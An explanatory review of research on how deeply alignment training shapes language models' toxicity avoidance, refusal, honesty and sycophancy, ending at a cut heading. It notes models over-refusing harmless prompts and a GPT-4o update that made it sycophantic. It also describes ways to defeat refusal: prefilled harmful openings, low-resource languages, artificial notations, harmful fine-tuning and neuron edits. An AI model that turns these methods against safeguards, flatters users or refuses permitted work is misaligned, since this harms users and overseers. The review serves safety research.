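# How deep alignment training goes: toxicity avoidance, refusal, honesty and sycophancy compared

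## What makes a trained behaviour shallow or deep

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it in stages to act as an assistant, partly by teaching it to avoid abusive language, refuse requests that would help someone do harm, tell the truth, and disagree with users who have the facts wrong. Behaviours that developers train in deliberately, like these, are called alignment behaviours. How deep each one goes is an open question. Training may have tied a behaviour to certain familiar wordings, or it may have given the model a general tendency to respond to the meaning of a situation. Developers want the general tendency because they cannot train the model on every case in advance. In October 2026, OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models need good judgment for situations that their instructions do not explicitly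 address.

Suppose a model refuses to tell a user how to get into a neighbour's email account without the neighbour noticing. The user then rewords the request to leave out anything that sounds like hacking, asks it in Swahili, and finally writes it in an artificial notation that the model has learned to read. The potential harm to the neighbour is the same each time, so the model should still refuse. If it stops refusing when the English wording is gone, training has produced a shallow mapping, which is a learned link from surface features of the input (wording, language, format) to a response. Refusing every version is evidence of an abstract disposition, a tendency that tracks what the request is about.

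The response also has to change when the meaning does. Someone who asks how intruders usually get into email accounts, because she wants to secure her own, uses nearly the same vocabulary and should get an answer. Models often fail to make this distinction. *TukaBench* (2026) tests jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safety training was meant to prevent, in African languages. It found that models refused harmless prompts at rates often near 50%. It tentatively suggests that safety training makes models react to unsafe-looking words and give too little weight to the purpose of the sentence.

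### The four behaviours

Toxicity avoidance means keeping insults, threats, slurs and similar language out of the output, especially when the prompt makes such language likely. It concerns the language itself, so a model that politely explains how to commit a burglary has still avoided toxicity.

Refusal means declining a request because an answer would help someone do harm. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) counts an answer as a genuine refusal only if it rejects the task or offers a safe alternative, not if it merely fails to help.

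OpenAI's revised guidance defines honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This differs from accuracy, because a model that repeats an error from its training text is wrong but not dishonest, while a model that asserts a claim it internally represents as false is dishonest. A test that only marks answers right or wrong cannot distinguish these cases.

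*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) defines sycophancy as agreement with a user's premises or preferences despite contrary evidence. The trained behaviour is resistance to it. Politeness does not count as sycophancy, because a model can acknowledge a user's view without endorsing a false premise. Written rules do not guarantee resistance. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI had already published detailed guidelines for its models.

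### What training changes

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous amount of text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that define it. Most of what it knows comes from this stage, including things nobody wants it to say. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should be aware of but should not assert in half of its answers. Developers select among the things a model could say by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to reproduce good answers to a set of prompts.

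Preference training usually follows. People or other models compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate model that predicts these judgments and then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate model and minimises a single quantity:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r(y_w) - \log r(y_l)]\big)\big], \qquad r(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

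Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $p$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and $p_0$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage began. The ratio $r$ therefore measures how much more likely training has made an answer. The function $\sigma$ maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1, the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over all the pairs, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the copy. At the start both ratios equal 1 and the loss $L$ is about 0.693. If the model then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on the parameters.

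The formula contains the probabilities of particular answers to particular prompts, but no term for why one answer is preferred. Suppose the preferred answer in one pair refuses to help with a burglary. An internal change that makes the model respond to the word "burglary" lowers the loss as much as one that makes it respond to the prospect of someone being robbed. The difference shows only on inputs outside the training set, so researchers have to look for it there.

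### Activations, probes and steering

Researchers can also examine a model's activations. For each token in a text, each layer of the model computes an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a line in this space along which one property varies, such as whether a statement is true. The simplest way to find the direction for truth is to run many true and many false statements through the model, average the activations of each group, and subtract the false average $\mu_0$ from the true average $\mu_1$, which gives $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$.

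Researchers use a direction $w$ in two ways. As a probe, it turns an activation $h$ into a score, $w^\top h$, and a good truth probe gives true and false statements clearly different scores. To steer, researchers add the direction to the activation while the model is running, giving $h + a\lVert h\rVert w$ with strength $a$, and check whether the behaviour changes. Steering can also mean removing a direction. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) acknowledges that it remains unclear why this works. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, that models encode many concepts as directions.

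A model may not act on a direction that a probe finds. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, using three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a continuous range of directions, from the plain difference between group averages to one that discounts whatever varies widely within a group. They set the strength so that each direction disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that detected the concept best differed from the one that changed the output best in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best directions for steering were closer to the plain difference. A probe can detect a concept from clues that accompany it but don't affect the output. So a probe that detects lies in many contexts shows that the information is present, but showing that it affects what the model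 does takes an intervention.

### Four tests of depth

"Deep" covers several properties, and a behaviour can have some of them without the others.

The email example concerned *stability*, which requires a behaviour to stay the same when the input changes form but keeps its meaning. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) writes this ideal as $A(\Pi(f(x))) \approx A(\Pi(f(T(x))))$, where $T$ is the change of form, $f$ is the model, $\Pi$ is a step that turns the model's answer back into ordinary text, and $A$ is a measure of how badly the answer breaks the rules. The paper measures departures from this ideal and does not assume that any model meets it.

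*Reach* concerns situations whose meaning itself is unfamiliar. A model trained on chat may later book travel or edit files, and a principle it has learned should still guide its behaviour there. A learned behaviour transfers when it appears in conditions absent from training. Transfer can be unwelcome, as in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples produces bad behaviour across many situations.

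A model's behaviour could be stable and far-reaching because of many separate habits rather than a *shared cause*. If a direction found in one context, such as English questions, also switches the behaviour on or off in another, such as Swahili or a coding task, that is evidence of a shared cause. A shared cause gives some reason to expect the same behaviour in untested cases.

The remaining property is *resistance to removal*, which is how much further training, or how strong an intervention, it takes to remove the behaviour. Often it has taken very little. Ulurmak and Kurban cite work by Qi and colleagues in which a small amount of harmful fine-tuning greatly changed the behaviour of GPT-3.5, now an old model. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise describes supervised fine-tuning as both a central tool of alignment and a key point of attack. This property seems to me the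 least tied to the others, since a small adjustment could affect behaviour everywhere and still be easy to reverse.

A behaviour can pass one test of depth and fail another. Suppose a bank trains its assistant never to reveal one customer's balance to another, and the assistant refuses in every language and notation anyone tries. The bank then gives it a spreadsheet tool, and when a customer asks for a chart comparing his savings with his neighbour's, the assistant draws it. The behaviour is stable but has poor reach. A behaviour can also be deep by all four tests and bad for customers. Suppose a rival bank trains its assistant to push savers towards the account with the highest fees. The assistant does so in every language, in both chat and spreadsheets, the behaviour works through a single internal direction, and retraining barely weakens it.

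Implanted beliefs can also be shallow or deep. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They tested whether the model used a fact in related tasks, whether it held to the fact under challenge, and whether its activations resembled those for true statements. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F). When a persuasive instruction in the prompt supplied the fact, the model applied it in indirect tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, but often abandoned it when another model argued against it. The fact could also be identified as false from the model's activations. Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with a fact, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text, often produced a belief that passed all three tests. Facts that contradicted basic science held up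 less well. A model trained to think gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to critique a text.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Much of the debate about depth goes back to *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no preference training. Human judges rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

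Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples involved toxic or malicious requests. The model answered safely on 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but on only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent, and it was more likely to answer unsafely when the intent was implicit. A shallow mapping would produce this pattern, but 30 prompts put to a 2023 model are weak evidence.

Later work supports some parts of the hypothesis better than others. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that gains in style and format level off after about 100 examples, while performance on reasoning tasks keeps improving with more post-training data (data used in any training after pretraining). *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the part of alignment that is restyling and found it concentrated at the start of an answer, where some researchers also locate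 a weakness of safety training. Restyling also affected substance, because openings that led the model to work step by step led it to correct answers more often.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, objected that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so supporters and critics of the hypothesis were arguing about different things. Supporters pointed to the small number of examples needed, the small number of parameters changed, or the success of prompting alone. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat all of these as short programs. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches a chosen score. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that are complex on their own become simple given a pretrained model.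 For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance.

Their tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, and they deliberately avoid the word "aligned". Applying the result to refusal or honesty would need a further argument, and I doubt that the obvious one works, because how much information training adds is distinct from how widely its effect generalises. If a model has already learned a concept of harm in pretraining, a few kilobytes connecting that concept to refusal could make it refuse wherever it recognises harm, while a much larger change might only add memorised phrases.

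In some models, researchers have traced refusal to a few components or directions and switched it off by altering them. Ulurmak and Kurban, reviewing this work in 2026, accept that refusal was modular in the models tested. They argue that this does not show that post-training affects only style, or that safety as a whole is a filter added to an otherwise unchanged model.

### When the model cannot read the question

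All of this depends on the model understanding the changed input. A model that cannot understand a request cannot give a harmful answer to it, and an evaluator who counts only harmful answers will record this failure to understand as good behaviour.

Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on text rewritten in an artificial notation. At first the model gave no harmful answers, but it also scored 0% on all three benchmarks of ordinary ability in that notation. After fine-tuning taught it to read the notation, it scored between 53% and 90% on the same benchmarks and gave harmful answers to 74.3% of the harmful requests, compared with 13.3% for the same requests in plain English. The fine-tuning data included some harmful examples, which may have inflated the 74.3% figure, but in other runs the gap also appeared after training on harmless examples alone.

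Natural languages raise the same difficulty. Nawal and colleagues asked four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to summarise the goal of harmful requests in English. The models identified the goal for 99.2% of English requests, but for only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, depending on the language. The researchers then used an automated audit, without human checks on its categories, to sort the answers that had counted as harmless. When the models had to reply in Chinese or Hindi, 40.0% of these answers were genuine refusals, while 51.5% either cited trouble with the language or were unusable. In Igbo and Swahili, only 17.9% were refusals. For larger models, refusals made up 70% to 91% of harmless answers in every language.

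The remedy is to measure ability on the same changed inputs and count failures separately from refusals, as *TukaBench* also does. This can change how a result is interpreted. Harmful answers from the four small models fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in the lower-resource languages, an apparent improvement, but the estimated share of refusals stayed near 25%. Nawal and colleagues then excluded requests for copyrighted text and split the remaining requests by whether the model had understood the translation. The harmful share was 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other language when the model had understood, but fell from 63.8% to 53.7% when it had not.

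## Toxicity avoidance: small changes that carry across languages

To measure toxicity avoidance, researchers usually give a model the opening of a text that is likely to turn abusive, let it write the next few words many times, and have an automatic classifier score each continuation. Most of the data used to train models to avoid toxicity is in English, but in the small models that researchers have tested, prompting in Spanish or Korean mostly does not bring the abuse back. This suggests that the training does more than teach a model to avoid certain English words.

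### English training, seventeen languages

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six multilingual models with DPO on English text alone. They used 24,576 pairs that Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) had built for *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. Each pair contains two continuations of the same Wikipedia sentence, both written by GPT-2. The preferred continuation is GPT-2's ordinary output, and the rejected one was written when the model was pushed towards toxic language.

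Li, Yong and Bach then gave the models about 1,000 prompts in each of 17 languages. Some were translated from English, and others were written to provoke abuse specific to a culture. For each prompt, they sampled 25 continuations of 20 tokens each. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, averaged over the languages.

| Model | Weights trained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
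| mGPT 1.3B | all | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | all | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | small adapter | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | small adapter | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | small adapter | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 8B | small adapter | 56.8% | 23.2% |

These percentages are higher than the share of all continuations that were toxic. A model that wrote something toxic once in 40 attempts, on every prompt, would score about 47%. The weaker results for the larger models probably reflect the training method more than size, because BLOOM 1.7B also stayed more toxic when the researchers trained it through an adapter, a small set of added weights (here under 2% of the total).

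Toxicity fell unevenly across languages. In mGPT, it fell least in Hindi, Korean, Czech and Arabic, which are also the languages with the least text in its pretraining data. It fell most in Romance and Germanic languages. Li, Yong and Bach argued that transfer depends on how similarly a model represents English and the other language. They tested this with bilingual sentence retrieval, which takes the model's internal representation of a sentence in Korean, for example, and checks whether the closest English representation is that of its translation. Across languages, retrieval accuracy correlated with the fall in toxicity at 0.73 in mGPT and 0.59 to 0.78 in the three other models for which they report it.

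An independent test also found transfer across languages but did not support this explanation. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, used the same pairs to train four instruction-following models with up to 9 billion parameters. DPO lowered toxicity in all four, in English and in other languages. Similarity between sentence representations predicted the size of the effect only in Gemma 2 9B. A language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web text, was a better predictor, with moderate correlations in every model except the two from the Aya family. Dutch improved little despite its closeness to English. The two explanations may overlap, since a model trained on more text in a language usually represents that language better.

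The transfer also had side effects. After English training, Llama 3.1 answered in the wrong language more often, and one toxic German continuation became harmless partly because it was no longer in German. The Aya models became less toxic without any such switching, but their text became less fluent.

Transfer also depends on the training method. When Neplenbroek and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning to the preferred halves of the same pairs, toxicity went up. Both runs used the same preferred text, so the benefit of DPO must come from lowering the probability of the toxic halves. Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, had mixed results with supervised fine-tuning on 300 neutral sentences in one language at a time. In Aya Expanse 8B, training on Spanish lowered average toxicity across the test languages by 10.4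 points from a baseline of 23.1, and training on German lowered it by 9.3. Training on English raised it by 2.0 points, and training on Hindi raised it by 9.6.

One Spanish prompt quotes a speaker threatening to kill gay people. Before training, mGPT continued with an insult. Afterwards, it closed the quotation and continued in the style of a news report. Neplenbroek and colleagues saw the same pattern in their least toxic continuations, which treated the abuse as part of a quotation or headline. The model changed register without objecting to the threat, and the training pairs required only that change.

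### How the training works inside the model

Explanations of this transfer centre on the MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, one in each layer of the model. A block contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. When the activation $x$ reaches the block, each neuron compares it with its key, and the block adds up the value vectors in proportion to the match:

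$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot x)$$

The number $m_i$ is the neuron's activation. The function $g$ leaves strong positive matches almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into small negative numbers.

Each value vector makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. If the model represents a token by the vector $e$, a neuron with activation $m_i$ multiplies that token's weight by $\exp(m_i\, e \cdot v_i)$, before the model rescales all the weights into probabilities. Suppose $e \cdot v_i$ is 2 for some swear word. At an activation of 1, the neuron multiplies the word's weight by 7.4, and at 0.2, by 1.5. Training can therefore make the word much rarer by lowering the activation, without changing the value vector.

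Lee and colleagues gave the first account of toxicity training in these terms, using GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. They trained a probe that separated toxic from harmless online comments with 94% accuracy, then found the value vectors closest to it in direction. Many of these promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the final layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305. DPO lowered it to 0.208 but barely changed the toxic value vectors. Their activations dropped because tiny changes to many weights in earlier layers together shifted $x$ away from the keys that activate the toxic neurons.

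On this account, training leaves the model's ability to write toxic text in place but bypasses it. Lee and colleagues tested this by slightly editing the trained model so that a few toxic neurons were easier to activate. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, about what it was before training, and fluency did not suffer.

Li, Yong and Bach extended the account to other languages by examining mGPT. Of the 100 value vectors closest to an English toxicity probe, 36 belonged to neurons that were active on toxic English prompts. Some of these vectors promoted words on one theme in several languages, such as sexual terms in English, Russian, Arabic and Malay. The neurons also responded to toxic prompts in many languages, and English DPO lowered their activations across all 17 languages. Lowering these 36 neurons' activations directly, without any training, cut average toxicity across the languages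 from 0.175 to 0.032. However, the researchers could find no toxic theme for at least 13 of the 36 vectors.

### Why toxic neurons explain only part of the effect

That intervention shows that the 36 neurons can control toxicity, but not that DPO works mainly through them, because DPO may lower their activations by much less than the intervention did. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, used activation patching to test whether DPO does work mainly through them. They took a model from before DPO, set the activations of chosen neurons to their average values after DPO, and left everything else alone. If DPO worked mainly through the toxic neurons, patching them should have reproduced most of the fall in toxicity.

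Patching reproduced little of DPO's effect. Patching the 256 neurons most closely aligned with the toxicity probe accounted for 23.9% of the effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, 3.1% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. Patching a narrower set, whose value vectors clearly promoted toxic words, accounted for 19.7% in GPT-2 medium and less than 2% in each of the other models. The earlier account was based on GPT-2 medium, the model that fits it best.

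Yang and colleagues then measured how much each neuron's contribution to the toxic direction changed. Since DPO barely alters the value vectors, the fall in a neuron's contribution is approximately

$$\Delta_i \approx (m_i^{\text{before}} - m_i^{\text{after}})\,(v_i \cdot w)$$

where $w$ is the toxicity probe scaled to length 1. The contribution falls if the value vector points towards toxicity and the activation drops, or if the vector points away from toxicity and the activation rises. Yang and colleagues split each case by whether the activation was positive or negative before training, which gives four groups.

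| Value vector points | Activation before | Activation after | Share in GPT-2 medium | Share in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards toxicity | positive | lower | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| towards toxicity | negative | lower | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| away from toxicity | positive | higher | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| away from toxicity | negative | higher | 50.9% | 25.5% |

The last row is the least intuitive. If a neuron's value vector points away from toxicity, with $v_i \cdot w = -0.5$, and its activation is −0.10, the two negatives multiply to a toxic contribution of 0.05. If training raises the activation to −0.04, the contribution falls to 0.02. Each neuron of this kind has only a small effect, but GPT-2 medium has tens of thousands of them.

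Patching all four groups lowered the toxicity score in Llama 3.1 8B from 0.496 to 0.278, compared with 0.241 for DPO itself. In Mistral 7B, patching lowered the score to 0.138, below DPO's 0.191. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the groups by definition contain every neuron whose contribution fell, which is 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons, and patching them leaves out the neurons whose contribution rose. A sharp drop in toxicity was therefore likely. The groups are also just a way of sorting these neurons, and nobody has shown that they are four separate mechanisms.

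Yang and colleagues avoided this circularity in a further experiment by using only the original model to choose the direction of each change. They changed activations by 1% in the 55% of neurons most aligned with the probe. The toxicity score in Llama 3.1 8B fell to 0.241, the same as with DPO, although the text matched real Wikipedia continuations less well. This is good evidence that many small shifts are enough to reduce toxicity.

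Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, reached a similar conclusion by deleting neurons' contributions. Removing the 500 most toxic vectors lowered toxicity scores by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B. Vectors that look harmless can promote swear words when their activations are negative, so the remaining neurons can restore the deleted toxicity. Duan and colleagues instead describe toxicity as a small set of directions that all layers share. As evidence, they showed that adding a direction from a middle layer to harmless activations in an early and a late layer also made toxic words the most likely output.

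This correction leaves the cross-language explanation incomplete. Yang and colleagues tested only English prompts, and the neuron-level work in 17 languages covers only mGPT and its 36 toxic neurons. The general idea still fits, because if a model represents a Korean insult much as it represents an English one, shifts spread over half the network could affect both. But nobody in this line of work has repeated the patching test in other languages.

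### Wide transfer, easy reversal

Toxicity avoidance is stable in that it survives a change of language that removes every English cue, provided the model has read enough of the other language. It looks easy to remove, though the direct evidence is one small edit to GPT-2 medium by people with full access to its weights. Yang and colleagues infer that larger models are similarly fragile and describe those models' harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked", but they did not try to reverse the training in their experiments.

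Shared representations can spread the effects of safety training across languages, but they can also spread its loss. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes work by Poppi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a small toxic dataset in one language undid safety training in others.

In the original GPT-2 result, training left the toxic vectors intact, but that doesn't show that the training was shallow. A model needs to represent abuse to moderate comments or translate a threatening letter, and a person who never swears still knows the words. The depth of the training depends on how reliably the model avoids using this ability, and in which situations. The evidence covers few situations, because almost all of it comes from short continuations of hostile text.

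### What toxicity scores miss

Twenty tokens is about one sentence, and Duan and colleagues scored only the first ten tokens. A model that opens with a neutral clause and turns abusive in the next paragraph would pass a test this short. These tests also don't cover long conversations, role-play or messages that a model writes on a user's behalf.

The toxicity scores come from automatic classifiers, usually Perspective API or Detoxify. Li, Yong and Bach chose their 17 languages because Perspective API supports them, so their study leaves out most of the languages where transfer should be weakest. Neplenbroek and colleagues note that Perspective API's developers retrain it often, so scores from different years may not match. According to Dan and colleagues, toxicity classifiers wrongly flag some dialects and miss slang in languages with little training data. They also criticise benchmarks made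 by translating English prompts, because these can miss insults that exist only in another culture. Li, Yong and Bach had some culture-specific prompts but did not separately analyse how much culture-specific toxicity their training removed.

Much of what these tests measure may be vocabulary. In one version of their editing experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the probe with a direction computed from ten words, five vulgar and five friendly, such as "hello" and "peace". Changing 1% to 60% of the neurons this way lowered the score in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.258, achieving 93% of the reduction from DPO. A simpler explanation is that avoiding rude words is enough for a good score, though the ten words may point to a wider concept of hostility.

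Text can be toxic without containing rude words, as in a polite paragraph explaining why people of some nationality cannot be trusted with money. There is little evidence on how much of this implicit toxicity remains after preference training. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained small models to avoid the tokens in their training text that most encourage toxic output. They report that this reduced explicit and implicit toxicity by up to three times compared with baseline methods such as DPO, which suggests that some of both remains after DPO.

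Studies of social bias show a similar gap more clearly, although bias is different from toxicity. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment. Explicitly biased answers about race fell from 49.6% to 8.1%, but in word-association tasks the aligned model linked "black" with guilt and weapons more strongly than before. When the same tasks used names that signalled race, the biased share was 38.5%, below the 50% that random assignment would give. The aligned model seems to have treated the word "black" on its own as a colour, so its training against racial bias did not take effect, as expected of a shallow mapping.

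*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found that as alignment training went on in two smaller models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, explicit bias fell, almost to zero in the 3B model, while implicit bias stayed roughly level. *Aligning to What?* (2025) reported from initial experiments that training on human preferences did not meaningfully change the covert racial bias that models acquire in pretraining, with any technique or dataset tested. If toxicity training works the same way, the behaviour that carries so well from English to Spanish is avoiding openly abusive language, and the training may leave politely worded contempt largely unchanged.

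### Why the contrast with refusal is uncontrolled

Li, Yong and Bach contrast their result with earlier reports that refusal of harmful requests transfers poorly between languages. The studies differ in too many ways to show that toxicity avoidance is the deeper behaviour. Li, Yong and Bach trained base models, which only continue text, on pairs devoted entirely to toxicity, then used a classifier to score the models' continuations of sentences for offensive wording. The refusal results come from other teams and include finished products such as GPT-4, whose training mixed many goals. Those teams measured whether models gave harmful help when asked, even if the wording was polite.

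The toxicity tests also leave out languages with little training data, where many of the worst refusal failures occur. Among the 17 languages they tested, Li, Yong and Bach found weaker transfer to those with less training data, which they consider consistent with the refusal studies.

There may still be a real difference between toxicity avoidance and refusal. A model can avoid toxicity by adjusting its wording as it writes, but it has to recognise what a request would lead to in order to refuse correctly. To test this, researchers would need one base model and two equal-sized sets of English pairs, one about toxic wording and one about harmful requests. They would then compare both behaviours in the same languages, after checking that the model understands the prompts in each.

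## How refusal is produced inside the model

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm, decide not to answer, and write the refusal. Any of these steps can fail while the others work. A model might miss the harm in an oddly worded request, or recognise it and answer anyway. Researchers have partly traced the three steps to different places in the model, mostly in open models of up to 72 billion parameters, because the work requires access to activations. The written refusal is the easiest step to observe, and it depends heavily on its first few words.

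### The opening of a refusal

Chat models tend to refuse in stock phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama 2 7B Chat, which began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, the version of Llama 2 from before alignment training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When they made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The base model had learned from ordinary text that an apology like this is rarely followed by help with the request. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely.

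To find out whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base models token by token. They took harmful answers that a third model had written, showed both models the instruction $x$ and the answer up to some point, and compared their predictions for token $k$ using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\, \log \frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

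The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before token $k$. If the models make identical predictions, $D_k$ is zero. Suppose that at the first position the aligned model gives "I" (as in "I cannot") a probability of 98% and "Sure" 2%, while the base model gives them 10% and 90%. Then $D_1$ is about 2.16. If at a later position the aligned model splits 50–50 between two words and the base model splits 45–55, the divergence is only 0.005.

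In both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence between the aligned and base models was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. After those first tokens, the aligned model predicts harmful text much as the base model does, so a harmful answer tends to continue once it has started. Later models show the same pattern. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that starting an answer with 25 tokens of harmful text cut refusal from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss.

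This kind of shallowness differs from a shallow mapping, which concerns the input. A model could detect a harmful request in any language or notation, and that detection could still affect only the first few words of its response.

The first few tokens of a response also affect how easily fine-tuning can remove refusal. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. The rate rose to only 4.6% when Qi and colleagues used the same examples but penalized changes to the model's predictions, much more strongly for the first five tokens than for later ones.

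### Why training changes so little after the opening

The two usual training methods give a model little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers do not start explaining how to commit a burglary and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for answers it writes itself, and once those answers reliably open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that could be penalized.

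The model also learns less from the later words of a refusal. If it gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the loss on that token is $-\log p$, and training raises the token's score in proportion to $1-p$, which is 0.98 when $p$ is 0.02 but only 0.05 when $p$ is 0.95. A base model gives "I" a low probability as the start of a reply to a request for instructions, but after "I cannot fulfill your" it can predict the next word. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that the training signal from later tokens nearly vanishes if the base model becomes almost certain of them. In the Llama models they measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening but stayed far from certainty, and they regard values around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language. At 0.5 the signal is still about half its maximum, so the model learns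 less from later tokens but does not stop learning from them.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also trace the problem to a training signal that weakens as the answer goes on, but give different reasons. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that produce them receive a signal from many parts of the answer. The signal at later positions passes through a longer context and becomes diluted.

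Bach and colleagues use "base-favored tokens" as a marker of unfinished training. These are tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does, and most turned out to be punctuation, line breaks and other formatting. Their existence proves little, because probabilities add up to 1, so any two models that differ must each favour some tokens. An intervention was more informative. Penalising these tokens while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was writing cut harmful continuations after a four-token bad start from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most ability benchmarks. The penalty pushes the model away from its base version at every position, so the result shows that a sustained difference can protect a model, but not that a weak training signal caused the original gap.

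### Training on recovery from a bad start

Developers can add training examples in which a model begins a harmful answer, then stops and refuses. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse immediately half the time, and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also trained it on harmless instructions paired with answers it had given before this training.

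The table shows how often the model went on to produce harmful content after a harmful opening of a given length.

| Length of harmful opening | Before recovery training | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model also diverged more from the base model over the later tokens, so the training had affected more of the answer. It also reduced the success rate of an attack absent from the training examples, in which an algorithm optimises prompts to defeat refusal. The rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one benchmark and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. The model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

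When Zhang and colleagues gave recovery-trained models hundreds of tokens of harmful text, the refusal rate fell steadily with length, to about 40% after 500 tokens. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that they describe as strongly aligned in depth, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. Recovery training seems to have taught models a habit that works best near the start of an answer, more than a general tendency to stop writing harmful text.

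### The refusal direction

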